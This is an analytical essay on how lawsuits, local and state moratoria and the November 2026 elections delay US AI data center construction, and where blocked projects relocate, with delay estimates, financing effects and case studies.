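The best public estimates of s came from a stock market fall. On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to limit data centers. Two days later, the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent and the Nasdaq entered a correction, a drop of at least 10 percent from its peak, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

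Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology companies, estimated that at least 10 percent of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned in the United States would now disappear. He wrote that up to 20 percent could face a much longer regulatory process (quoted in Oreskovic (2026), *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). Analysts at the bank UBS thought construction pauses could put at risk about 30 percent of the US capacity expected in 2028 (Mawson (2026), *AI rout brewing before Democrats won US mid-terms*).

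For d, the law firm Beatty Wozniak's advice to allow 12 to 24 months for an appeal is a reasonable range. Epoch's figure for training power supports a T of 12 months. The table applies these values with no replacement:

| Case | Share affected (s) | Delay (d) | Capacity, share of plan | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders in Pine Island and Boulder City | 1.5% | 12 months | 99.3% | 4 days |
| Ives's low estimate | 10% | Never built | 90% | 1.8 months |
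| UBS's estimate | 30% | 12 months | 85% | 2.8 months |
| UBS's estimate | 30% | 24 months | 77.5% | 4.4 months |

The first row is the closest to what lawsuits and appeals alone have achieved. The two orders together held up at most 437 MW. If the 30 GW of AI power at the end of 2025 doubled in a year, 437 MW would be 1.5 percent of the new capacity. A 12-month delay is a generous assumption, since neither stoppage had lasted six months by early December. Adding the Digital Gateway at its likely pace of construction would raise the lag to about five days.

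The other rows mostly reflect political obstacles. The Ives and UBS estimates cover bans, pauses and slower approvals as well as lawsuits, and only in the United States. UBS's 30 percent is the share that could be at risk, so the share that arrives late should be smaller. Ives counted data centers rather than megawatts, which may understate the affected capacity if opponents find the largest sites easier to organize against.

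The lag depends most on the share of late capacity that developers replace on time. In UBS's case with a one-year delay, the lag is 2.8 months if they replace nothing, but only eight days if they replace 90 percent. Developers seldom say whether one site replaces another, so this share, r, is also the hardest value to estimate. The length of the delay matters less. Increasing it from the 5 months so far in Pine Island to the 32 months in Cerrillos raises the lag from 1.4 to 5 months. The doubling time hardly matters, because the lag is still 2.4 months if capacity doubles every seven months.

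### When one company loses a site

The model treats the world's computing as a single pool, which can hide a severe loss for one company. If xAI had to close Colossus 2 entirely, it would lose most of the computing it uses itself, while the world would fall about ten days behind. This estimate assumes that the world's computing, about 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, triples in 2026, as Epoch estimates it did in 2025. Colossus 2 would then hold about 3 percent of the total.

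An order against the first 27 Southaven turbines could remove between a quarter and a third of the power Colossus 2 needs at full capacity, including cooling. It would also affect Anthropic, which has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. xAI says Southaven also supports Google's Gemini. A shutdown could therefore hurt xAI and two of its competitors without disrupting OpenAI or Meta.

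OpenAI also nearly lost a planned 1.4 GW site in Saline Township, equal to nearly three-quarters of all the capacity it had at the end of 2025. If the township had blocked the project permanently and OpenAI had found no substitute, the company would have been about 12 percent short of the 12 GW that Epoch uses as an example for the end of 2027. At the growth rate needed to reach 12 GW, that shortfall amounts to a delay of about seven weeks.

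Frontier compute growth may depend more on individual sites over the next few years. Epoch AI projects that only three sites will set new records for computing capacity between October 2027 and January 2028: Google's Goodnight, a QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and Meta's Hyperion. Record sites had fallen behind their usual trend, and in *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI expects Cedar Rapids and Hyperion to bring them back to it. A long halt at either could delay the record by a year, though the world's total computing capacity would barely change.

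A frontier model may not need a record-breaking site. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. With its chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed, Colossus 2 could perform that many operations in about two days, and a site a tenth as large could do so in less than three weeks. Other developers may train with far more, but on these numbers a company that lost its largest site could still train a leading model at a smaller one, though it would have less computing left for experiments and for serving customers.

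Companies can also rent computing when a site closes. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can outbid other users for some of the rest. Renting is expensive in a tight market, and Epoch reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent that year. Smaller AI companies and university labs would then bear some of the loss instead of frontier developers.

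Frontier developers may not always be able to replace compute lost to a blocked site by outbidding other users. Epoch calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 percent of the world's AI compute, and their compute grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 80 percent within five years. There would then be few other users to outbid, so a blocked site would be much more likely to reduce frontier compute.

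### Better algorithms

Even a shortage of compute would not slow AI progress proportionally. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better ways to train models with the same hardware, has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

OpenAI's published data fit that view. The company measured how well 13 of its models, before fine-tuning, predicted text from its own code. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, their prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's computing power began to grow seven times faster that month, so better methods probably explain much of the change.

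But better methods come from experiments, which need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to:

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labor stays the same and research compute falls to 85 percent of plan, as in UBS's one-year case, progress is about 7 percent slower. At 95 percent of plan, progress is about 2 percent slower.

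The formula may understate the effect, because AI does a growing share of the research labor and also runs on chips. If AI did all of that labor, and the amount of labor were proportional to computing, a 15 percent shortage of computing would slow progress by 15 percent. But a company can protect its research by taking computing away from customers, though it would lose revenue. Tadepalli concludes that the importance of research compute favors rules that restrict it directly, but a zoning suit can't do that.

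### Financing and the projects nobody sues

Lawsuits could have a larger effect on projects that are never sued than on those that are. Developers of large data centers usually borrow before they build, and their lenders often want permits that opponents can no longer appeal. A pending suit can therefore delay a loan even if the plaintiffs eventually lose. If lenders come to see data centers in general as legally risky, they may charge every developer more or turn some away, even without another court order.

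At Lake Mariner, one of five sites being built for Anthropic, the developer, TeraWulf, bears the risk that a court halts construction. TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75 percent to supply 378 MW to Fluidstack, a cloud company that provides the capacity to Anthropic, and has committed to finish the buildings. Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building when it is ready, and Google's promise to cover missed rent takes effect only when the lease begins, so neither would protect TeraWulf if a court stopped work before then. Once TeraWulf had drawn the whole loan, a one-year halt would cost it about $248 million in interest with no rent coming in.

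Epoch thinks the risk of construction delays is one reason the rate is as high as 7.75 percent despite Google's support. But it doesn't separate legal delays from those caused by late equipment or bad weather, so it's unclear how much of the rate reflects lawsuits.

The November sell-off suggests that investors see more risk in companies that rely on debt. By midday on November 5, CoreWeave, which has borrowed heavily to build data centers, was heading for a two-day fall of 18 percent. Meta was down 3.4 percent that day. Ives also moved his forecast for when the industry's spending growth will peak from 2028 or 2029 to 2027, citing slower construction and the politics of Texas in particular. If he is right, politics has already changed how much companies will invest.

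Other causes contributed too. Chip stocks had fallen 20 percent from their peak before the election, and the asset manager State Street said the vote had sped up a correction already under way. Invesco, another asset manager, pointed to higher interest rates and doubts about the huge sums going into AI. Ives still expected the big technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. Neither State Street nor Invesco thought the election had changed the long-term case for AI investment.

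A higher interest rate alone would probably not stop many projects, because a company that expects to earn billions from a site would pay the extra interest. The debt for Anthropic's five sites comes to about $10.6 million per megawatt. At that level of debt, if legal risk raised the rate by one percentage point, it would add $106 million a year to the interest on a 1 GW data center. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has estimated that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion including the computers, so the extra interest each year would be about 0.2 percent of the total cost.

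A refusal to lend is more serious, and smaller developers are the most exposed to it. Google, Microsoft and Meta have paid for much of their construction from profits, but they are becoming less able to do so. In June, Epoch projected that capital spending by the five largest cloud builders would begin to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. As these companies borrow more, lenders' opinions will matter more to frontier compute.

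Insurance could work in a similar way, but there is even less evidence for it. Policies that cover a late opening generally pay only when physical damage, such as a fire, causes the delay, so the developer and its lenders usually bear the cost of a lost permit. No public data seem to show insurers raising prices or refusing cover for data centers because of environmental or zoning suits.

A few lawsuits could plausibly have consequences well beyond the sites involved, mainly by making lenders more cautious about financing data centers. The clearest evidence so far points the other way. Investors lent $15.2 billion for Anthropic's five sites before construction began, and $4.5 billion more for its chips without any guarantee from a larger company. Those deals came before the November election, so the terms of the next loans will be better evidence of whether lenders have changed their minds.

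## Where blocked projects go

The data center industry expects blocked projects to move. *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026) quotes Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, warning after the November 2026 elections that investment would go "to other communities that have not shut themselves off". Diorio has an incentive to say this, because a county is less likely to refuse a project if it expects a neighbor to take the tax revenue. He may still be right, but nobody has publicly traced many stopped projects to a new site.

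### Athenry and Viborg

In February 2015 Apple announced two data centers of the same size, one in Athenry, in western Ireland, and one in Viborg, Denmark. It expected to open both in 2017.

Apple applied in April 2015 to build on a 500-acre site in Athenry, according to Silicon UK's *Apple Cancels Plans For Galway Data Centre*. Objectors argued in court that Ireland's planning board should have assessed Apple's whole plan for eight data halls, not just the first. They said the full plan would have raised demand on the national grid by 6 to 8 percent, according to The Irish Times' *Apple scraps plan for €850 million data centre in Athenry*.

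The High Court ruled for Apple on October 12, 2017, after what Fortune's *Apple Finally Gets the Green Light* (2017) described as a two-year planning delay. On May 3, 2018, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the objectors' appeal. Apple withdrew about a week later, saying delays "have forced us to make other plans", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Apple cancels 1bn Irish data center after planning delays* (2018). The Supreme Court later dismissed the appeal, according to the headline of The Irish Times' *Supreme Court dismisses residents’ appeal over Apple’s Athenry data centre*.

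Apple built its Danish center in Viborg, but sources disagree about when it opened. Fora's *Planning delays have forced Apple to abandon plans* reported in May 2018 that the center had started running in recent months, while Silicon UK described it as still under construction. Silicon UK was probably closer, because Apple announced in September 2020 that the center had recently begun operating. If so, Viborg opened about three years late without a court fight like Athenry's, so Athenry might also have been late even if nobody had sued.

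Because the company, the year and the design were nearly the same, the comparison is good evidence that legal delay can end a project the developer wants, even when the developer keeps winning in court. But it covers only one pair of sites, and Ireland and Denmark differ in more than their planning courts.

Apple had planned Viborg from the start, so building it replaced nothing, though people also cite the pair as proof that a blocked data center just moves to another country. A replacement would have to be extra capacity. The best candidate is a second Danish data center, a $921 million project that Apple announced in July 2017, according to MacRumors' *Apple Ditches Plans for Irish Data Center* (2018). Apple dropped that plan in 2019. "Other plans" could mean that Apple expanded its existing sites, rented space, or needed less capacity than it had expected.

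### Four American projects after a setback

The table follows four American projects. In three of them the developer stayed within about a mile of where it started.

| Project | Setback | Distance moved | Time lost | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Blue, Arizona | Tucson refused annexation, August 2025 | None | Up to 8 months | Air cooling; Amazon apparently left |
| Power for Colossus 2 | Permit fight at Colossus 1 | Across the state line, about a mile from the data center | None visible | 27 turbines by December 2025, without a permit |
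| Townsite, Nevada | City planning commission voted no, May 2026 | To federal land nearby | 3 months so far | Federal agency in charge; approval since thrown out |
| Digital Gateway, Virginia | Court voided the rezonings, March 2026 | No replacement announced | Abandoned | At least 1.7 GW not built there |

Beale Infrastructure kept the same 290 acres for Project Blue after Tucson refused to supply city water. The company had originally planned to pay for an 18-mile reclaimed-water pipeline, the Arizona Daily Star reported, but air cooling made it unnecessary. State regulators approved a power agreement for the site 4–1 in early December 2025, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). Site work was under way by April 17, 2026, as Schutte (2026) reported in *Site Work Begins at Project Blue Data Center Near Houghton and I-10*.

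That was eight months after the council's vote, but the developer would have needed some of that time anyway. City of Tucson's *Project Blue Updated Fact Sheet* (2025) had listed the first phase for "as soon as 2027", so the project may not have lost much time.

The change in cooling apparently prompted Amazon to withdraw from Project Blue, according to Construction Reporter's *Giant Project Blue Project in Arizona Moving Forward*. If so, Amazon presumably still needed the computing and could have found it in any of its other regions without telling anyone in Tucson. A tracker that counts canceled sites would miss such a move, because the Tucson site wasn't canceled.

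xAI moved its power supply and left its computers where they were. Its subsidiary acquired the Southaven land in July 2025, the same month that Shelby County required modern pollution controls at Colossus 1, and Mississippi's regulator asked for no permit at all. The timing doesn't prove that xAI was escaping the stricter regulator, because Colossus 2 is next to the border and the nearest suitable land may simply have been on the other side. Still, this is the clearest American example of a data center company ending up under looser rules after a fight over stricter ones. The region gained nothing from the state line, since Memphis and Southaven share the same air. And the move carried a legal risk of its own, which became obvious when Judge Brown rejected xAI's main defense.

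Townsite tried something similar in Boulder City. Kump writes that the city's planning commission voted 6–1 in May 2026 against moving the data center forward on city land, and that the federal approval for 88.5 acres nearby followed a month later. Townsite had already applied for that approval in November 2025. A developer who applies in two places at once loses almost no time when one application is rejected. Townsite lost time only because the federal approval then failed too.

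For the Digital Gateway, the only evidence of where investment went is a regional trend. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group, which tracks the cloud industry, told Northern Virginia Magazine that investment is shifting inland toward Texas and the Midwest, according to All Virginia News. He attributes the shift to local opposition and the availability of power. Since Northern Virginia is short of power, some of that investment would have gone inland even if every county board had approved the projects before it.

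### How much gets replaced

There seems to be no public estimate of what share of blocked capacity developers replace elsewhere. Rogelberg reported that Natelli Investments cited changes to the zoning ordinance when it withdrew a 250 MW project in Wake County, North Carolina. An outsider could not tell whether whoever would have leased the site found 250 MW in another state.

Cleanview, a market intelligence firm, estimates that about 40 percent of pending American data center capacity is in states whose newly elected governors promised to stop or pause construction. This is the closest available figure for how much capacity will move, but it measures all the capacity at risk. Developers will move some of that capacity, and some will go ahead during a pause because it already has permits.

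In the delay model, a one-year pause on 40 percent of all planned capacity would put the industry 3.9 months behind if developers replaced none of that capacity, and 1.8 months behind if they replaced half of it on time. The real lag should be shorter, because Cleanview counts only American projects and many of those projects will never go ahead for other reasons.

### What economists found about factories

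Economists have studied the related question of whether strict air rules drive factories away for decades. The Clean Air Act lets them test this because counties that fail a national air standard face tougher rules than counties that meet it.

The best-known study is Michael Greenstone's *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002), which used about 1.75 million plant-level observations from the federal census of manufacturers. For each of four pollutants, Greenstone compared the growth of plants that emitted it in failing counties with the growth of similar plants in passing counties. He also compared them with cleaner plants in the same failing counties, because a failing county might be declining for reasons unrelated to air rules. He found that between 1972 and 1987, polluting industries in the failing counties lost about 590,000 jobs, $37 billion in capital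 and $75 billion in output (in 1987 dollars), relative to the passing counties.

Greenstone's figures measure job losses in failing counties relative to passing ones, which can differ from the national loss. If a company puts a factory with 100 jobs in a passing county because the failing county next door is too strict, the failing county is down 100 jobs and the passing county is up 100. The gap between them is 200, although the country has lost no jobs. Greenstone acknowledged that his figures could include such moves and therefore don't measure a national loss. His study is still strong evidence that rules change where industry grows.

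*Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Polluting Industries* (2000), by Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson, found that failing the ozone standard cut the number of new plants in polluting industries by 26 to 45 percent. Rema Hanna's 2010 study of American multinationals found that firms subject to the tougher rules increased their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent. Some production therefore went abroad, but the increases were modest given that the rules applied for decades.

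A data center with its own gas turbines closely resembles these factories because it falls under the same air rules. One that runs on grid power emits little on site, so the obstacle is usually zoning. A factory owner facing a strict air rule can stay by paying for cleaner equipment, but a company can't reverse a county board's refusal by spending more.

Data centers can also be farther from their customers than factories can, because their product travels by fiber-optic cable. A company can train a model a thousand miles away at almost no extra cost. But few places can deliver several hundred megawatts within a year or two, a constraint that furniture factories didn't face. Greenstone's numbers alone are therefore a poor guide to relocation. A refused data center should move more readily than a factory while sites with power are available, but much less readily once they are scarce.

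Recent work on data center siting describes where projects go but doesn't explain why. *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans* (Bickerton, 2026) cites an April 2026 Pew Research Center study on the spread of new American data centers into rural areas. Refusals near cities could have caused some of that spread, but so could cheap land. A better test would compare projects that narrowly won a local vote with projects that narrowly lost, then follow the companies behind both. Several votes on data centers have been as close as 4–3, so the data may already exist.

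### Cities and counties that have closed

A blocked project can move only if another jurisdiction will accept it, and by late 2026 many local governments had at least temporarily stopped accepting data centers. Counts vary widely. A Bipartisan Policy Center report found 54 local moratoria in July, according to S&P Global. The National League of Cities counted 76 in August, including failed attempts. *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) put the number of paused jurisdictions at 632 in September.

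Adhikari's figure comes from GatherGov, a company that searches records of local government meetings, so it probably includes small towns that the other two missed. GatherGov covers more than 9,000 cities and counties, so only about 7 percent of them had paused data centers. Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that most of the local moratoria are pauses while officials write standards, and many should expire within a year or so.

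Opposition is spreading quickly, though. The number of active groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, according to Rogelberg. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers and backed some kind of restriction in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Kump cites an early Ballotpedia count of 38 of 41, which is probably lower because it included only bans and pauses.

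Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, while Granville, Urbana and other towns banned them altogether. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that some of these votes rejected real proposals and others were preemptive. A preemptive ban in a town without a large power line removes a site that no developer wanted. Counting towns therefore exaggerates the shortage of sites, and counting the closed sites that have power would be much more informative.

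### State moratoria

A statewide pause is harder to avoid than a local one. Legislators in 14 states proposed moratoria in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch. Twelve of the 14 bills tracked in the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) were still at the introduction stage in June. Virginia's bill would have covered data centers as small as 1 MW, while the bills in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin started at 100 MW.

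Maine nearly became the first state with a moratorium on large data centers. In April its legislature passed a ban, lasting until November 2027, on approving data centers of 20 MW or more. The House vote was 79–62, according to JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026). Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24, saying she would have signed it if it had exempted a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. Her successor, Hannah Pingree, has also called for a pause.

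New York instead became the first state with a moratorium. Its legislature passed one lasting a year in June, and on July 14 Governor Kathy Hochul imposed one by executive order. The order requires the state's environmental department to stop reviewing incomplete permit applications for data centers of at least 50 MW while another department studies their effects, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). Developers with complete applications are better off. Nearly 12 GW of data center requests were waiting to join New York's grid in May, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state* (2026). That equals 40 percent of the power needed for every AI chip sold through 2025. But New York was never the industry's main destination, and many of those requests were probably speculative.

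### Texas changes its mind

Texas matters far more, because a quarter of the country's planned AI construction is there, according to a CNN figure that Bickerton cites. It was also the obvious place for blocked projects to go. When Hill County paused data centers in May, apparently the first Texas county to do so, an official named Holcomb complained that developers had found "a sweet spot in a state that has limited regulations" (Insurance Journal, *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke*, 2026). Keith Wright, who heads the government of Angelina County, said his county had no authority to stop development and that state legislators had deliberately limited its powers (FOX 4, *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*).

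The state then closed the door itself, in three steps:

1. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting for a grid connection. None could move forward until it was finished, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The grid operator aimed to finish by December, as Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*.
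2. In September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers until the companies had completed the audits.
3. In November Gina Hinojosa defeated him after promising a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections. She takes office on January 19, 2027.

Hinojosa has promised to pause new data center permits. She wants companies to use union labor, stop using nondisclosure agreements and prove that households won't pay more for power or water. Cleanview estimates that the pause could affect up to 88.4 GW of capacity. It would not stop sites that already have permits, so it would mostly affect capacity due in 2028 or later. In an August poll of Texas voters, 57 percent opposed a data center in their own community and 30 percent supported one, so a pause is politically feasible.

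Developers take a risk when they rely on states that overrule their towns. Texas counties have so little power that a developer had few local boards to persuade, but one governor could halt projects across the state. Bickerton reports that by July xAI had investigated several Texas sites for a data center at least as large as its two in the Memphis area. Those plans now depend on the new governor and legislature. Georgia, another state developers favor, has also elected a governor who called for a pause.

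### Where developers can still build

Some states are instead trying to attract data centers. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that exempts certified data centers from county and municipal rules, including zoning and noise limits, Kump writes. Louisiana rewrote zoning rules and passed a sales tax exemption to attract Meta's Hyperion campus to a parish where nearly a quarter of residents live in poverty. Meta has now committed more than $50 billion to the campus. In an Associated Press survey of voters, support for a local data center was highest in Wyoming, West Virginia, Louisiana and Mississippi.

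Kump thinks data center capacity is moving to places where residents can't refuse it or can't afford to. That description fits West Virginia better than Louisiana. Kump concedes that a poor parish that accepts a $50 billion project may have made a sensible choice. Richer places have accepted data centers for the same reason.

Federal land is another option. The Bureau of Land Management is considering at least 35 data center-related applications covering more than 24,000 acres in six western states, according to a count by the Center for Western Priorities that Kump cites. After the Boulder City ruling, each probably needs a real environmental study but not a county board's vote.

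Developers can also try offering better terms to places that have closed to data centers. OpenAI now says it will pay for grid upgrades and sign no secret deals with local officials, and in July it voided a nondisclosure agreement with a Georgia county. Better terms don't always work. In Ashville, Ohio, 81 percent of voters rejected a deal for two data centers.

On this evidence, the United States may be running short of places that will accept a data center, have spare power and can be ready by 2028, though it is not running out of places that will accept one. A single lawsuit barely affects the supply of such sites, so a company that loses in court has a good chance of finding another. When several large states pause new data centers at once, every developer looks for the same remaining sites, and the share of blocked projects replaced elsewhere should fall.

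### Moving abroad

The Gulf states have money, land and gas, and their governments can approve a site quickly. In May 2025 OpenAI and G42, an Emirati AI company, announced a 1 GW data center in Abu Dhabi within a campus planned for 5 GW. The project gives OpenAI somewhere to expand if American sites fail, although most of the American lawsuits came later and so cannot have caused it.

Chips are the first limit. In 2023 the U.S. Commerce Department began requiring a license to export the most advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 it authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. Each company could run very roughly 100 MW of computing with that many chips, a fifth of the hypothetical 500 MW site. A company that wanted to move a gigawatt of computing would need much larger approvals, and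 an administration that wants AI built in America could refuse them or attach conditions.

The second concern is security. The Gulf is within range of Iranian missiles and drones, and the United States attacked Iran in 2026. A developer also has to protect its models from theft by people with access to the building. Classified work such as Grok's for the American military would be especially hard to move, because the government controls where that work can run.

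Moving abroad doesn't necessarily solve the power problem. Turbines and transformers come from a small number of manufacturers that sell worldwide, so a project in Abu Dhabi joins the same waiting lists as one in Ohio. Europe also has shortages. Data centers used about a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, and by then the grid operator had largely stopped accepting new ones around Dublin, so the Athenry objectors' worry about the grid looks reasonable.

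Data centers in orbit would have no neighbors or zoning boards to object to them. On November 19, 2026, Google booked a rocket launch for early 2029 to test satellites carrying its AI chips, each satellite with about as much computing power as one server rack, according to Kump. If a rack draws 100 kilowatts, replacing one 500 MW data center would take 5,000 of these satellites.
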